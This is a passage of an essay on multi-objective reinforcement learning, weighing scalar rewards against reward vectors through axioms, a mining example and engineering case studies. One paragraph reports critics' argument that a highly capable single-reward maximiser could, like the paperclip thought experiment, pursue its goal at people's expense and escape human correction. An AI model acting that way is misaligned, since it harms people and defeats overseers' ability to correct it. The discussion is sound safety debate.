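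Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the last point in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also work for single rewards, but not vice versa. This is correct as a statement about notation, but it doesn't show that vectors can express more goals, because a suitable function might always convert the longer vector into a single reward.

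They also object that weighted sums miss policies where the front bends inwards, and that no single number can represent strict priorities. The objection about weighted sums is weaker than it looks, because Silver and colleagues mention risk-averse utilities and so don't mean only weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues' better argument is that a single reward discards information. Suppose the company records only its revenue at prices of 0.7 and 0.3. Revenue of 5.9 could come from yields of (8,1) or (5,8). If the prices swap, the first is worth 3.1 and the second 7.1, but the revenue record is the same for both. A learner that has kept the vector can evaluate its policies at the new prices immediately.

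Vamplew and colleagues argue partly from biology that any account with a single objective is limited. Animals seek food, water and company, and the value the brain puts on each changes with hunger and thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is critical of the reward hypothesis but doesn't accept that having several drives is enough to refute it. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and a weighting that depends on hunger becomes an ordinary reward if hunger is part of the state. According to the paper, the hypothesis has trouble with goals such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget.

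### What a single reward requires

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a preference over probability distributions of *histories*, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Then they list five axioms:

- *Completeness*: the preference gives a verdict on every pair.
- *Transitivity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R.
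- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is preferred.
- *Continuity*: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility, and the fifth is new. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five if and only if it has a utility function, averaged over chance in the usual way, that they can build up one step at a time:

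$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where t · h is the history h with the step t in front of it, and r(t) is the reward for that step alone.

The mine example shows how a reasonable goal can break the independence axiom. Suppose the company wants as much of the first mineral as possible, provided that its average yield of the second is at least four thousand tonnes. It prefers B to A, because A yields only one thousand tonnes of the second mineral. If each is mixed with C at even odds, the mixture with A averages (4.5,4.5) and the mixture with B averages (2.5,6). Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one with A gives more of the first mineral, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example. An SER owner who ranks options by the smaller of the two averages also violates independence with these figures, since B scores 4 and A scores 1, but the mixture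 with B scores 2.5 and the mixture with A scores 4.5.

The constraint also violates continuity. The company ranks B above C and C above A, but mixing B with even a small chance of A lowers the average of the second mineral below four, so no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as C.

An ESR owner who scores each season by the smaller total satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. With no earlier rewards, this owner prefers (4,4) to (0,5), but after a first step of (5,0), the preference reverses. The fifth axiom rules this out because it only lets an earlier step multiply the strength of a preference by a factor that is never negative. A single reward still works if it can depend on the past, as in the earlier conversion, where each step's reward is the amount by which it raises the score. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms always allow such a reward, though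 calculating it may require remembering the whole history.

| How the company judges | Can a single reward express the ranking? |
|---|---|
| Known weighted sum | Yes |
| Smaller total, season by season (ESR) | Yes, if the reward can depend on running totals |
| Smaller average (SER) | No, independence fails |
| First mineral, with a minimum average of the second | No, independence and continuity fail |
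| Strict priority for the first mineral | No, continuity fails |
| No verdict between A and C | No, completeness fails |

This answers the objection only for people who accept goals from the lower rows. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Miura that vectors of rewards can express strictly more goals than single rewards in Markov decision processes, but note that the extra goals all break at least one axiom. Someone who thinks rational goals must satisfy the axioms will therefore see no gain from using vectors. But a hospital may have to keep average waiting times below a legal limit, and breaking an axiom seems a poor reason to call that goal irrational.

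When the axioms hold and the scalarisation function is known and permanent, the analyst loses nothing by putting it inside the reward. Analysts usually keep a vector because one of those conditions is missing. *LEMUR* (2026) gives a recent example from machine learning. Training on human comparisons usually reduces them to one reward, which can conflate distinct criteria. *LEMUR* instead learns a separate reward model from each stream of feedback and trains a set of policies with different trade-offs.

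In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that maximising one reward is dangerous in a very capable system. Silver and colleagues had described an agent that learns tool use, persuasion and even how to build a company in order to collect round pebbles. Their critics think this resembles the thought experiment in which a machine consumes everything to make paperclips. Adding safety objectives would help only if the scalarisation function gave them enough importance, so a vector reward is not a safeguard in itself. The critics claim, more modestly, that people can review and correct a trade-off more easily if the system keeps the objectives separate, and they admit that this might not be enough to control a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

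### Five complaints about hand-tuned rewards

Few engineers derive a reward from axioms. Most adjust one by hand until the behaviour looks acceptable, and Hayes and colleagues make five criticisms of this approach.

Two of them came up earlier. Engineers try only a few of the possible functions, and they make trade-offs that somebody else should make. They also can't easily predict how the weights they choose will affect which policy is best. In the mine, raising the weight on the second mineral from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing, because A remains the best policy. Raising it to 0.6 switches the company to C and multiplies the yield of that mineral by eight.

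The third complaint is that a single reward does little to explain an agent's choices. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has knocked over a vase and is asked why it didn't swerve. A robot with one reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog or gave that danger too much weight.

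They also object that additive rewards can't express every preference and that a system trained on a single reward needs retraining when people change their minds. The first objection follows from the axioms.

Of these complaints, only the limit on what a reward can express shows that a single reward is sometimes impossible. The others show only that it can be a bad way to work. Engineers could search more systematically while still using one reward at a time, and a robot could maximise one number and keep separate estimates for its explanations.

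The two wet-clutch studies mentioned earlier are examples of this routine. A wet clutch is a transmission part in which a piston presses plates together in oil. A fast piston engages the clutch quickly but may cause a jerk. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) first learned a control signal on an approximate model that simulated part of the process. They then transferred it to a real clutch and improved it there with a different reward, based on the measured torque loss.

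In *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) returned to the clutch problem with several scalarisation functions. They compared the approximate Pareto fronts that each function could reach, and used a simple search over the functions' settings to find further trade-offs efficiently.

Some of the resulting policies were better than those of 2012, which is good evidence against stopping at the first reward that works. It is weaker evidence against single rewards as such, because Brys and colleagues also turned the objectives into one number before each optimisation. The vector was most useful in judging the policies, since the researchers needed separate measurements to see which trade-offs they had found and which were missing.

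### Separating reward from utility with one objective

If the purpose is to separate the record of what happened from the judgement of how good it was, the number of objectives shouldn't matter. Vamplew and colleagues reached this conclusion in their 2024 paper, which also contains the mining contract described earlier. In their framework, a learner can prepare policies for many utility functions at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case with one reward and a utility function that leaves the total reward unchanged.

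Besides the contract, they apply the idea to the discount factor γ, which textbooks usually list as part of the decision process. Vamplew and colleagues regard it as part of the user's utility, because two people in the same environment can discount differently. They describe gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances. Say a small nugget worth 3 is two steps away and a large one worth 10 is twelve steps away, and the collector has time for only one. The large nugget is better if

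$$10\,\gamma^{12} > 3\,\gamma^{2},$$

which means a discount factor above about 0.887. Normally a designer fixes the factor before training, and the user never sees that a slightly different value would have sent the collector elsewhere. Under the proposal, the user sees both policies and picks one.

Attitudes to risk work in a similar way. Suppose a user scores a policy by the average of its worst outcomes, and can choose what share of outcomes to count. As before, usual operations yield six thousand tonnes, while exploratory digging yields either fourteen thousand or two thousand with equal chances. Digging scores better only if the user counts a share larger than 75%. Most methods fix that share in advance and return one policy.

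The most striking application is a user who wants enough and no more. Vamplew and colleagues give the score

$$u_{\omega}(R) = -\,|\omega - R|,$$

where R is the total reward and ω is the target. With a target of six, policies that yield four, six and nine score −2, 0 and −3. The Pareto front for one objective contains only the policy that yields nine, so an analyst who leaves the function with the chooser would offer only the policy this user likes least. Roijers, who had found it hard in 2013 to imagine a natural function that falls when a reward improves, is among the authors of the 2024 paper. A defender of the front can answer that the user has a second objective, such as leaving resources for others, and that the analyst forgot to record it. With that objective included, taking nine no longer dominates taking six.

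Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could get the same behaviour by changing the reward. A separate function lets the user compare several targets without new training, but it makes learning harder, as any nonlinear function of the total does.

Reward and utility are also harder to separate than the proposal suggests. In the contract example, the utility function includes the price and the penalty, which are facts about the contract, and even the reputational cost is partly a forecast of lost customers. A discount factor may represent impatience or the chance that the mine will close next year. Somebody therefore has to decide which facts go into the utility function and which into the rewards. The most practical rule may be to put into the function whatever the user might want to vary after seeing the policies.
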